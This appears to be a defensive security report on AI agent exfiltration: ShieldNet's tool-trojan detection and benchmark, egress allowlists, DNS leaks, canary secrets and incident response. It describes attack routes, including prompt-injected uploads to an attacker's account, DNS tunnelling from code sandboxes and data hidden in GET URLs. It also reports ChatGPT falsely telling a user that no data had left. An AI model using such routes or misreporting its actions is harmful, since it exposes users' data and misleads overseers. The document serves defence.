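Existing detection rules help little with MCP calls. In Sohail's test, decryption exposed terminal commands, database queries and file paths inside the calls. Suricata, which compares traffic with known attack signatures, checked them against 44,236 rules and produced no useful alerts. The lack of alerts was mostly correct, because the calls imitated ordinary tool use. However, Sohail points out that the rules contain nothing specific to MCP and would also miss an unauthorised call.

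A defender can also check tool calls without decrypting anything. Gerstenhaber and Johnson describe checks inside the agent's software, which can examine the arguments before encryption and cover local tools that create no network traffic. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists products that do this, such as MCP Defender, which blocks malicious calls in coding tools like Cursor and VS Code. The operator of the tool's server can make a final check just before the tool runs. These checks are more thorough than a proxy's, but each covers only the software that includes it, while a proxy covers every remote connection that passes through it.

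### How ShieldNet works

Checks on the tool call itself miss tool trojans, whose malicious action is in hidden code. Yuan and colleagues built ShieldNet to detect that action from the traffic it produces. The current version of their paper, dated 2 December 2026, describes how ShieldNet handles each tool call.

ShieldNet runs on the agent's machine. It sends web traffic through an interception proxy and also records every packet on the network interface. It blocks UDP traffic on port 443 to stop programs from using HTTP/3, which would bypass the proxy. According to Cloudflare's *HTTP/3 inspection*, the company's commercial gateway also does not inspect HTTP/3 unless the customer turns on a separate proxy for UDP.

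The software then converts the packets into a list of events in order of time. Each event is a record

*eᵢ* = (*tᵢ*, *τᵢ*, srcᵢ, dstᵢ, sportᵢ, dportᵢ, *πᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

where *tᵢ* is the time, *τᵢ* the type of event (a DNS query, for example), and src and dst the two addresses. The next two entries are their ports, *πᵢ* is the transport protocol, and *aᵢ* holds details such as packet length or the name in a DNS query. ShieldNet removes traffic unrelated to the tool, such as software updates.

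It adds the decrypted web requests and replies to this list as extra events. Replacing the matching packets would have shortened the list, but Yuan and colleagues found that matching by time could also remove unrelated packets.

Finally, ShieldNet writes each event as a line of text and gives a language model the list and a description of the possible attacks. The model outputs the name of one attack or the word "benign". The researchers trained it on labelled examples, starting from a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. It takes about one second per call on average, and the decrypted traffic stays on the machine.

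### The benchmark

Yuan and colleagues also created MCPTrojanBench, a collection of real MCP tools with malicious code added. They took 1,226 tools from 139 servers and wrote scripts for 29 attacks from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A coding agent inserted the scripts without changing the tools' descriptions or outputs. This produced 24,756 trojaned cases and 1,224 harmless ones, where a case is one combination of server, tool and attack.

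The attacks include C2 over web protocols, relays through legitimate web services, exfiltration over a C2 channel and transfers in small pieces, but not scheduled transfers. Many of the other attacks, such as scanning the local network, have little to do with outside channels.

The researchers tried to keep easy clues out of the benchmark. Each trojan used randomly chosen addresses, some of which harmless tools also contacted. The script first sent a test signal to confirm that an attack worked, and the researchers removed this signal before recording the benchmark traffic. They trained ShieldNet on 30 servers and tested it on the other 109, and kept three attacks and 17 categories of server out of the training data.

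### Results

The researchers compared ShieldNet with 12 other detectors. A tool counted as flagged if a detector raised an alert on any of its runs. The table includes balanced accuracy, the average of the share of trojans caught and the share of harmless tools passed:

| Detector | Evidence used | Harmless tools flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Tool descriptions | 4.5% | 0.028 | 0.485 |
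| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions | 0.9% | 0.026 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4.1 | Agent transcripts | 2.1% | 0.050 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.2 | Agent transcripts | 1.2% | 0.026 | 0.501 |
| Suricata | Network traffic | 0.0% | 0.062 | 0.516 |
| Safe-NID | Network traffic | 100.0% | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 28.4% | 0.886 | 0.762 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 26.5% | 0.897 | 0.780 |
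| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | Network traffic | 94.2% | 0.884 | 0.445 |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 2.2% | 0.998 | 0.987 |

F1 is misleading here, as the row for Safe-NID shows. About 95% of the cases are malicious, so a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.974. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a detector that never raises an alert. ShieldNet does well on both F1 and balanced accuracy.

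The scanners and transcript judges scored low because the benchmark's design left them nothing to find. The benchmark does not include tool poisoning.

The large models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 read the same traffic as ShieldNet and flagged 12 to 13 times as many harmless tools. Their most common mistake was treating routine ARP requests between the test machines as an attacker's scan. Machines on a local network use ARP to find one another. The models also scored near zero at identifying exfiltration over C2 channels and transfers in small pieces, which resemble the agent's normal calls to its model provider.

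ShieldNet had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on traffic from the same kind of test environment and the large models had not. It also detected the three attacks missing from its training, with F1 scores between 0.949 and 0.982. The lowest score was for web protocols, the technique closest to an ordinary C2 channel over HTTPS. Yuan and colleagues say ShieldNet detected the three new attacks because it had learned what harmless agent traffic looks like and flags anything that doesn't fit. If they are right, a company whose network carries different background traffic might have to retrain it.

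Without decryption, ShieldNet still caught nearly all the trojans, but the share of harmless tools it flagged rose from about 2% to 89.7%, and its balanced accuracy fell to 0.551. Decryption mainly prevented false alarms, because the agent's calls to its model provider otherwise looked like encrypted exfiltration.

### Alerts while a tool is running

ShieldNet can also examine traffic as it arrives. By default, it classifies the latest 100 events each time 50 new ones appear, and raises an alert if any of these windows looks malicious. Smaller windows give faster alerts but more false ones. Yuan and colleagues measured this on 2,603 harmless and 2,900 malicious recordings:

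| Events per window | New events between checks | Harmless recordings flagged | Attacks caught | Mean delay after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2.9% | 99.4% | 5.8 seconds |
| 50 | 25 | 10.1% | 99.6% | 2.7 seconds |
| 30 | 15 | 16.5% | 99.7% | 0.4 seconds |

Reducing the delay from 5.8 seconds to 0.4 raises false alarms on these recordings from about 75 to about 430. The delay starts at the end of the attack, so even the fastest setting would on average detect the attack too late to stop a secret from leaving in one request. For a continuous channel, a six-second delay hardly matters, so the slower setting seems better.

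### How the results might change in normal use

Trojans are much rarer in practice than in the benchmark. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls in a week, and ten of them are malicious. ShieldNet has a false positive rate of 0.8% when it judges calls one at a time, so it would raise about 800 false alarms. Even if it caught all ten malicious calls, only about one alert in 80 would be real.

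More generally, if a share *p* of calls is malicious, and the detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of harmless calls, the share of alerts that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *r* = 1 and *f* = 0.008, this is 99.96% when *p* is 95%, but 1.2% when *p* is 0.01%. Neglecting the effect of *p* is known as the base-rate fallacy. Here are the results for the same 100,000 calls, on the generous assumption that every detector catches all ten attacks:

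| Detector | False positive rate per call | False alarms | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldNet, one call at a time | 0.8% | 800 | 1 in 81 |
| ShieldNet, default streaming | 2.9% | 2,900 | 1 in 291 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.7% | 12,700 | 1 in 1,271 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.3% | 13,300 | 1 in 1,331 |

At five minutes each, ShieldNet's 810 alerts would take an analyst more than 67 hours to review. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to be 80 times lower, or about 0.01%.

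Grouping the alerts by tool would make the work more manageable. ShieldNet's 22 false positives at the tool level were mostly tools that send data to outside web services, such as advertising and social media. Once an analyst has cleared such a tool, its later alerts need less attention. However, the rule of flagging a tool after one alert would not work well for heavily used tools. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of a false alarm, a harmless tool would have a 55% chance of at least one in 100 calls (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

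A better test would measure the share of a tool's calls that raise an alert. In the benchmark, every trojan acts each time the agent calls it, so ShieldNet would flag nearly all calls to it. But a real trojan might act on one call in 200, and it would raise alerts about as often as a harmless tool. Yuan and colleagues did not test trojans that wait, act only under certain conditions or send data slowly. Continuous exfiltration often works in these ways, so their results are better evidence about conspicuous trojans than about a channel built to last for months.

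### Matching traffic to the user's task

An analyst facing 800 alerts can ask whether the user's request explains the traffic. One of the benchmark's trojans is a tool that returns the current time. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a user asks for the time in India, and the recording contains the following events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:58:45 | The agent sends the user's question to the model provider |
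| 22:58:45 | The model replies with a call to the clock tool |
| In between | Dozens of requests to a device on the local network, using a protocol for managing network equipment |
| 22:59:01 | The agent sends the tool's result, the correct time, to the model provider |
| 22:59:02 | The model gives the user the answer |

GPT-4.1 classified this recording as harmless because the user had asked for the time and received it. ShieldNet detected the attack, which stole the device's configuration. Telling the time does not require contacting network equipment or take 16 seconds.

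The proxy decrypts the agent's requests to the model provider, which include the user's question, so the recording gives the defender both the task and the traffic. The method works best when a task needs few connections. A request to research a company could justify visits to hundreds of sites, and the check-ins of a compromised agent could be among them.

A stated task is also weak evidence if an attacker wrote it. When an agent follows an injected instruction to upload a document, the tool call and the traffic match. The defender has to compare both with the user's original request, which is near the start of the conversation. An injected instruction could also mislead a detector that reads the whole conversation, for example by describing the upload as a routine backup.

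### Reading WebSocket messages after the upgrade

An intercepting proxy can read the WebSocket upgrade request like any other web request, but the connection then carries WebSocket frames, which the proxy needs separate support to decode. mitmproxy reassembles the fragments of each message and records its content, direction and time. It can also hold a message back.

Zeek produces an event for every completed message. According to *WebSocket Keywords*, Suricata can remove the client's masking and search the content, up to a size limit the operator sets, for a fixed string. It may not yet cover every WebSocket connection, because OISF, the foundation that develops Suricata, still listed support for WebSocket over HTTP/2 as in progress in early 2026.

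Several commercial products do not read WebSocket messages after the HTTP upgrade request. Cloudflare's *WebSocket traffic* says that, at least as of mid-2025, its gateway logged the request that opened the connection but did not inspect the messages, so an operator could only allow or block the whole connection. The gateway in Ping Identity's *Proxy WebSocket traffic* also passes messages through without reading them. The proxy in Diladele's *HTTP Upgrade and Web Sockets* refuses upgrades when HTTPS inspection is on, and if an administrator exempts a site, the proxy stops reading any of that site's traffic. Skyhigh Security's *Websocket Control*, by contrast, describes a rule that administrators can set to filter WebSocket messages.

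A company may therefore believe it inspects all its agents' traffic when it actually reads only the request that opens each WebSocket. A defender can check this by sending a harmless marked message through a WebSocket and looking for it in the proxy's log.

Even a proxy that decodes every WebSocket message may get less information than it would from HTTP, because a message may be only a few bytes in a format specific to one application. ShieldNet's results offer little guidance on WebSocket traffic, since none of the benchmark's 29 attack descriptions mentions it.

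### Canary secrets

A canary secret is a false password or other unique string that a defender plants where an intruder is likely to find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send it anywhere, so if it appears in outgoing traffic, something is probably stealing data. A random 128-bit string will almost never appear by chance, which mostly removes the base-rate problem. The method works equally well whether the theft happens in the first minute or the sixth month.

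The search is simple once the proxy has decrypted the traffic. Suricata's string search would be enough for WebSocket messages. Debian's *websocket-inject-message.py*, a sample script for mitmproxy, drops a message if it contains the word "secret", and a defender could look for a canary in the same way.

AI agents make it harder to choose where to hide a canary. If an agent opens a file containing the canary during normal work, the runtime includes the text in its next call to the model provider and triggers a false alarm. Ignoring calls to the provider would prevent this, but would also miss a relay like the one in Darktrace's test. It is safer to put the canary in a file that the agent can reach but has no reason to open. If the canary then appears in a call to the model, that is a sign that the agent has opened an unexpected file.

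A search for the exact string fails if the attacker encrypts or compresses the data first, as the agents at Hugging Face often did. A false password can still reveal the theft if the defender sets an alert for any login attempt that uses it. The alert comes only when the attacker tries the password, which may be weeks after the theft.

### What interception costs

Some connections fail when a proxy intercepts them. An application with a pinned certificate accepts only the certificate or authority that its developer chose, so it rejects the proxy's. Cloudflare's *TLS decryption* lists other problem cases, including mutual TLS, in which the client must prove its identity with its own certificate, which the proxy cannot forward. Encrypted Client Hello also interferes because it hides the server name, which the gateway uses to decide which rules apply.

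Administrators often solve these problems by exempting the application from decryption, but then they can't log its requests or search them for sensitive data. If they exempt a popular file-sharing service, the proxy can't read any traffic relayed through it. A trojan that pins its own certificate can't connect through the proxy unless its destination is exempt, and repeated failed connections are a reason to investigate.

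The proxy also becomes an attractive target because it handles the access token in every tool call and whatever the agent sends to the model, which may include the user's email. Anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate any site to the machines that trust it. *Common pitfalls of breaking up HTTPS connections* (2022) recommends keeping the key of a shared proxy in dedicated hardware. If the proxy runs on the user's own machine, reading the key should at least require administrator rights.

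ShieldNet uses this second arrangement. Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the detector or the operating system, but a trojan runs with the user's permissions. By default, mitmproxy stores its key in the user's home folder, where a tool running under the same account could probably read it. The proxy and its key should therefore be under a different account or on a separate machine.

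Interception can also weaken the encryption. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* explains that the client can verify only its connection to the proxy and must rely on the proxy to check the real server. Researchers found that only three of 32 interception products matched the TLS security of modern browsers, according to Virus Bulletin's *Security products and HTTPS* (2017). Products have changed since then, but buyers should still test whether a product rejects invalid certificates. The US National Security Agency also advised organisations to decrypt traffic only once as it passes through a network, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (2019).

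Employees' privacy limits what a company may decrypt. On 29 January 2026, France's data protection authority, CNIL, adopted a recommendation on web filtering proxies. Mondaq reports that such proxies process personal data and must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The 2025 draft of the recommendation advised employers to decrypt only traffic to domains not on their approved list, and not to keep the contents of requests, according to Fox Rothschild's *Web filtering what employers need to know* (2025).

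That advice protects employees who visit their bank, but it makes a compromised agent harder to find. If a company approves its AI provider's domain and does not read the traffic, it could not detect a relay there from the content. The final recommendation (CNIL, 2026) does not resolve this conflict, because it does not cover the analysis of outgoing traffic or data loss prevention. A company could decrypt its agents' traffic while collecting much less data about its staff if it ran the agents on separate machines, under accounts that no employee uses for private browsing. The agents' prompts may still contain personal data, so the company would also need to limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

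## Restricting outbound traffic and responding to a live channel

Defenders have to detect a channel before they can close it, and by then a secret may have left in a single request. A firewall that blocks every unapproved destination can stop that request without determining whether it is malicious. Choosing which destinations to approve is difficult because an agent needs some of them to do its work, and an attacker can use many of the same ones.

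### Default-deny egress

Under default-deny egress, an agent can connect only to destinations that someone has approved. The usual design has four parts:

1. An isolated environment. The agent's commands run in a container or virtual machine with no direct route to the internet.
2. A forced proxy. The only way out leads to a proxy outside that environment, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all.
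3. An allowlist. The proxy checks the host name in each request and refuses any that is not on the list.
4. Separate rules for reading and uploading. The agent may be able to read from many sites but send data to only a few.

For the agent looking up trains, the list might contain the railway sites, the user's mail and calendar services and the model provider. If the agent followed instructions on a railway page to send the user's email to a site not on the list, the proxy would refuse the connection. The proxy has to run outside the agent's environment because an attacker who controlled the agent's shell could otherwise change the list.

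A proxy can separate reading from uploading by HTTP method. Programs normally use GET, HEAD and OPTIONS to request information, and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE to send or change it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting in the cloud version of Codex that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. TLS encrypts the method, so a proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to apply such a rule. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) explains that the local version's read-only mode refuses SOCKS5 connections, which are general-purpose tunnels, because the proxy can't check whether the encrypted traffic inside only requests data.

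Read-only access still lets some data out, because a GET request can carry data in its URL. Suppose a site accepts URLs of up to 2,000 characters and each character carries 6 bits. One request could then carry 1.5 KB, which is enough for a password, while a 1 GB file would take about 670,000 requests. A WebSocket also usually starts with a GET request, after which the client can upload freely, so a read-only rule has to refuse WebSocket upgrades. Calls to a model provider and to remote MCP tools use POST, so the operator has to allow uploads to each of those destinations individually.

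### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's agent

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer these controls for their coding agents, but with different defaults. The table follows the documentation they published between June and November 2026:

| Agent | Network access by default | Main choices for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on the user's machine | The sandbox is off, so commands have the user's own access | Turn on the sandbox, which starts with an empty allowlist |
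| Claude Code, in Anthropic's cloud | A preset allowlist that includes package registries | Add domains, drop the preset list, or allow all or no access |
| Codex, on the user's machine | Off for commands | Turn it on, with or without a filtering proxy |
| Codex, in OpenAI's cloud | On during setup, then off while the agent works | Allow chosen domains, with or without uploads |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | A firewall with a recommended allowlist | Add domains or single paths, or turn the firewall off |

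Codex has the strictest defaults, but a user can easily loosen them more than intended. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access for local commands is unrestricted once a user turns it on, unless the user also turns on the filtering proxy. Cursor, by contrast, gives its cloud agents internet access by default and lets customers restrict it.

The restrictions also have gaps. Anthropic says the local sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to Claude Code's own web-fetching tool, local MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically alongside the agent). GitHub says its firewall covers processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not MCP servers or setup steps, and warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. Neither restriction would therefore cover a tool trojan in a local MCP server. Anthropic advises anyone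 who wants a single boundary to run the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine.

Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox in two cases. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux machine lacks a required package, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try to rerun it outside the sandbox, subject to the user's permission settings. Administrators can turn off both behaviours for everyone in an organisation.

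The preset allowlists are broad. The Codex list has about 70 entries, including github.com and google.com. The list for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes wildcards for Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where any customer can rent storage. These entries are convenient for developers, but each is also a possible relay. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can open a path for exfiltration. GitHub's firewall can be more precise, because an operator can approve one project's path on a server instead of the whole server.

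Organisations can also stop individual repositories from adding addresses to the allowlist. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that administrators can do this and set one policy for every repository. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, where people review the agent's code, showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar address there has good reason to investigate.

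Some protections target persistence instead of traffic. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from editing the agent's settings, skills and scheduled tasks, even in folders where they can otherwise write. Codex makes its own configuration folder read-only. These restrictions would make it harder to use an injected command to plant an instruction that survives the conversation.

### Uploads to someone else's account

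An allowlist normally approves a whole domain, which may serve millions of accounts, including an attacker's. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed how an attacker could exploit this in Claude's code-running tool. By default, the tool could reach only package managers and a few other approved domains, including Anthropic's own API. A document with hidden instructions led Claude to save the user's latest conversation to a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's domain was approved. Each file could be up to 30 MB, and an attacker could upload several.

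Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, but said five days later that this was a mistake and that such flaws were in scope. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the same route in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, as Willison (2026) reported.

Anthropic has since changed Cowork's design. According to InfoQ (2026), a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now accepts only the session token that Anthropic issued to that machine, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks certain headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch a page on the agent's behalf. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix, which was to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

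An account rule would not have stopped Darktrace's test, because the attacker used the victim's own key. InfoQ concludes more broadly that approving a domain grants access to every function behind it. A company whose developers use Claude only to write code could allow calls to the model and block file uploads and memory stores. The proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to tell these functions apart, and someone would have to update the rule whenever the provider added a function.

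Anthropic applies this kind of rule to GitHub in its cloud sessions, where a dedicated proxy answers API requests only for repositories the user has attached to the session. In the 2025 case where a malicious file led an assistant to access a developer's private repositories, such a proxy would have refused requests for any repository the developer had not attached. It would not protect a private repository attached to the same session as the malicious file.

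### Name lookups

A sandbox can block all web traffic and still leak data through DNS. When a program looks up a name, the resolver (the server that answers lookups) may have to query the server responsible for that domain. Whoever runs that server can read the name, so a program can send out a secret by putting it in the name, without connecting to that server directly. The server can also send instructions back in its reply.

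Researchers at Check Point found this gap in ChatGPT's code-running environment. According to Claw Times, the environment blocked web requests but not DNS lookups, so an attacker's prompt could use lookups to send out conversations and uploaded files without any warning to the user. In one demonstration, ChatGPT told the user that it had not sent the data anywhere, which shows that a model's own account is not reliable evidence of whether data has leaked. The researchers could also use lookups to run commands in the environment. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, before Check Point published its report on 30 March.

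Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a hosted environment for running agents' code, had a similar gap. Amazon had advertised it as having no external network access, but the security group Unit 42 used DNS lookups to send data and commands in both directions, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026). Amazon then directed customers towards a private-network mode with a DNS firewall. In their own October 2026 experiments, Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, found that blocking web traffic was not enough and that a resolver limited to approved names closed the path.

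Commands that seem harmless can create the same problem. In May 2025, Rehberger reported to Anthropic that Claude Code let several network utilities run without the user's approval, and that each could leak data through a lookup. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes his proposal to require approval for them.

A forced proxy is simpler, because the agent's environment then needs no DNS for outside names. The agent sends the proxy a host name, and the proxy looks it up only after checking the allowlist. Claude Code's local sandbox works this way and blocks direct UDP traffic, which carries most DNS lookups. Codex's proxy also checks the address each name resolves to before connecting, partly to stop an approved name from leading to a private address on the company's network. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" and recommends also enforcing restrictions at a lower network layer if an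 attacker might control the DNS replies.

### Upload budgets and connection limits

An upload budget limits the total data an agent can send over a period. Suppose an agent normally uploads an average of *μ* a day with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the days are independent. Its total over *n* days then has a mean of *nμ* and a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*. A budget three standard deviations above the mean is

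*nμ* + 3*σ*√*n*

A channel that adds *x* a day will push the average total over this budget if

*n* > (3*σ*/*x*)²

The expense-report agent in the earlier baseline example had a standard deviation of 1 MB a day. For a channel of 2.4 MB a day, the formula gives a window of 1.6 days, so a two-day budget would be enough to catch it. Catching a channel of 0.6 MB a day would take a window of more than 25 days, so a company should set budgets over several periods. For the coding agent, which had a standard deviation of 60 MB a day, catching the 2.4 MB channel would take a window of 5,625 days, or more than 15 years.

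The coding agent therefore needs a separate upload limit for each destination. Most of its uploads probably go to the model provider and the service that hosts its code, so the limit for any other site can be close to zero. For the model provider, a rule restricting which accounts or functions the agent can use is more useful than an upload limit.

A budget also limits the damage if nobody notices the channel. Over 30 days, the expense agent's budget would be about 166 MB and its normal uploads about 150 MB, which leaves roughly 16 MB for an attacker. Stealing a 1 GB archive at that rate would take about five years, but a password is small enough to fit within any practical budget.

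WebSockets need a time limit because many proxies check the rules only when a connection opens. If an administrator removes a site from the allowlist, an existing WebSocket to that site may stay open for days. Closing every WebSocket after an hour forces the client to make a new handshake, which the proxy can record and check against the current rules. The old permission then lasts at most another hour, or 30 minutes on average if the rule changes at a random moment. An attacker's program can still reconnect if the destination remains on the list, so the limit helps mainly by creating a record of connections and applying new rules to those already open.

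The limit would interrupt a long voice call or remote browser session. An operator could instead tie each connection to a task and close it when the task ends. This would disrupt less work and also disconnect a process that keeps running after the agent exits.

### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent can use a password or an API key without having it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the operator stores a key as a "network secret" and lists the hosts that may receive it. The agent sends its request without the key, and a proxy adds the key after the request leaves the virtual machine. Claude Code's local sandbox can instead give commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value on requests to approved hosts. The proxy must decrypt traffic to do this, and Anthropic still describes that feature as experimental.

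Codex's cloud service instead makes secrets available to a setup script that installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work. This is safer than a proxy that adds the key, since a compromised agent can't use the secret at all, but the agent also can't call any service that requires it.

Willison quotes Anthropic's reasoning that an attacker can't exfiltrate credentials that never enter the sandbox. That is correct, but an attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy and read whatever the account can read. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox helps once the defender closes the channel, because the attacker then has no key to use from another machine.

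The protection covers only keys that operators store this way. Anthropic warns that anyone who uses a cloud environment can read its ordinary environment variables. Anthropic's local sandbox also lets commands read credential files unless the user lists them for protection.

### The loss of usefulness

Haryati and Zychlinski argue that cutting off all network access makes an agent nearly useless, because it can't install packages, call APIs or read documentation. That claim seems too strong for coding agents. Codex's cloud service downloads what a project needs during setup and then works offline by default, which is enough for many repairs to an existing program. The claim is much closer to the truth for agents that do research or book travel.

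Letting an agent read cached web pages instead of live ones is a good compromise for some research. By default, Codex's search tool uses an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, so the agent doesn't contact the sites themselves. A malicious page in the index could still inject instructions, but the agent would not leak a secret by following a link to the attacker's site. The agent loses access to very recent or obscure pages, so it might not find today's train times.

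Strict rules also break ordinary tools. In Claude Code's local sandbox, most database drivers can't connect because they ignore the proxy, and Docker, a common program for running containers, doesn't work. A user can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access and no network filter. If an allowlist keeps blocking legitimate work, users may therefore exempt commands, which can be riskier than allowing a few more domains. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can take trial and error.

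A company can avoid some of these compromises by dividing the work between two agents. One reads the open web without access to private files or credentials, while the other handles private data and connects only to the company's own services. If the web agent passes text to the second agent, the text may contain an injected instruction, but the second agent has few places to send data.

### OpenAI's network changes after July 2026

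Putting a server on an allowlist can also open a path to anything that server can connect to, as OpenAI learned from its package server. OpenAI has since said that it prohibits direct and indirect internet access for high-risk research work, which may use only a cached internet service. Other research work can fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case.

OpenAI is also adding independent network controls around the sandbox and around the larger group of servers it runs on, so that a flaw in one set of controls does not compromise the other. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network rules. OpenAI now monitors even approved connections for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual volume. It is also adding deception-based tripwires, which use the same idea as canary secrets, and automated tests that check whether the restrictions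 still work.

OpenAI's new response rules address the slow reaction to earlier warnings. The system that monitors models' reasoning is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. The total of about an hour is far less than the company took on 19 July. When it published the rules in August, OpenAI was still developing a tool that could stop evaluations across all its systems.

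These measures are expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. A company with a few office agents could copy the network restrictions for much less, because it need not keep open-ended hacking experiments running.

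### Responding to a live channel

When a defender finds an active channel, the safest order is to block outbound traffic, preserve the logs, remove planted instructions and scheduled tasks, replace credentials, and then watch for renewed contact.

The defender should cut outbound traffic first, because every other step takes time that the attacker can use to steal more data, delete evidence or set up another route. The block should be on a firewall or proxy that the agent can't control and cover all destinations, including DNS, because blocking only the known address leaves any backup channel working. The defender also has to close existing connections, since a new firewall rule may not affect an open WebSocket. Stopping the agent is less reliable than cutting its traffic, because a hidden process can keep running or restart the agent.

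In Anthropic's cloud agent service, a change to network access reaches running sessions within about a minute, but only for traffic that goes through the allowlist. GitHub traffic, MCP connectors and requests to hosts with stored secrets take other paths, so the operator has to disconnect them separately. Archiving the environment prevents new sessions, but existing ones continue with their stored secrets still attached.

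Investigators sometimes leave a channel open for a while to learn more about the attacker. This may be reasonable if the agent can access only canary data. If it can access real data, each new batch adds to the loss, and the proxy can still record failed check-ins after the channel is blocked.

Before cleaning anything, the defender should copy the agent's memory, configuration and transcripts, the list of running processes, and the proxy and DNS logs, because the files that keep the attack going are also the best evidence of how it started. Switching the machine off would destroy anything held only in RAM. A cloud machine may also disappear without anyone deleting it, since Anthropic, for example, pauses an idle session's virtual machine after a few minutes and may later reclaim it.

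Some of these records exist only if someone turned them on before the attack. Codex doesn't export its activity logs by default. Exported logs can contain tool results, approval decisions and the proxy's record of allowed and blocked connections, according to OpenAI. They leave out the text of users' prompts unless an administrator includes it. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports all exclude Claude Cowork activity, so a company that uses Cowork has to arrange its own logging.

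Once the evidence is safe, the defender can remove whatever would restart the channel. The search should cover memory and identity files, heartbeat instructions, scheduled tasks, skills, MCP servers, added chat channels and registered devices. Rebuilding the machine from a clean copy is more reliable than deleting suspicious lines, as long as the defender does not restore the old workspace afterwards.

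A planted setting can expose new credentials if it isn't removed before they are issued. Backslash Security describes a flaw in older versions of Claude Code that let a project's settings file redirect the agent's requests to another server before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this in January 2026 by requiring the user's agreement first, but Backslash Security found that a later version still followed such a file in any folder that counted as trusted, and that the requests included the user's login credential. If a defender left the file in place and logged in again, the agent's next request could send the new credential to the attacker.

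An attacker who already has a password can still use it from their own computer after the defender cuts the agent's egress. The defender should therefore disable the most valuable credentials at the same time as cutting egress, even though this stops legitimate work, but wait until after the clean-up to issue new ones, from a machine the attacker never controlled. The defender also has to look for keys, tokens or accounts that the attacker created with the old credentials, since these may keep working after the originals are disabled.

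The agent can then go back online with a shorter allowlist. Contact with the attacker may resume, however. OpenAI's agents, for example, regained internet access less than two days after the company rebuilt its package server. The defender should set alerts for blocked requests from any machine to the attacker's known addresses, for any use of the revoked credentials, and for changes to the agent's memory or scheduled tasks. These alerts should stay on for several times the longest check-in interval in the logs. If a forgotten task contacts the attacker once a week, six days without an alert are weak evidence that the clean-up worked.
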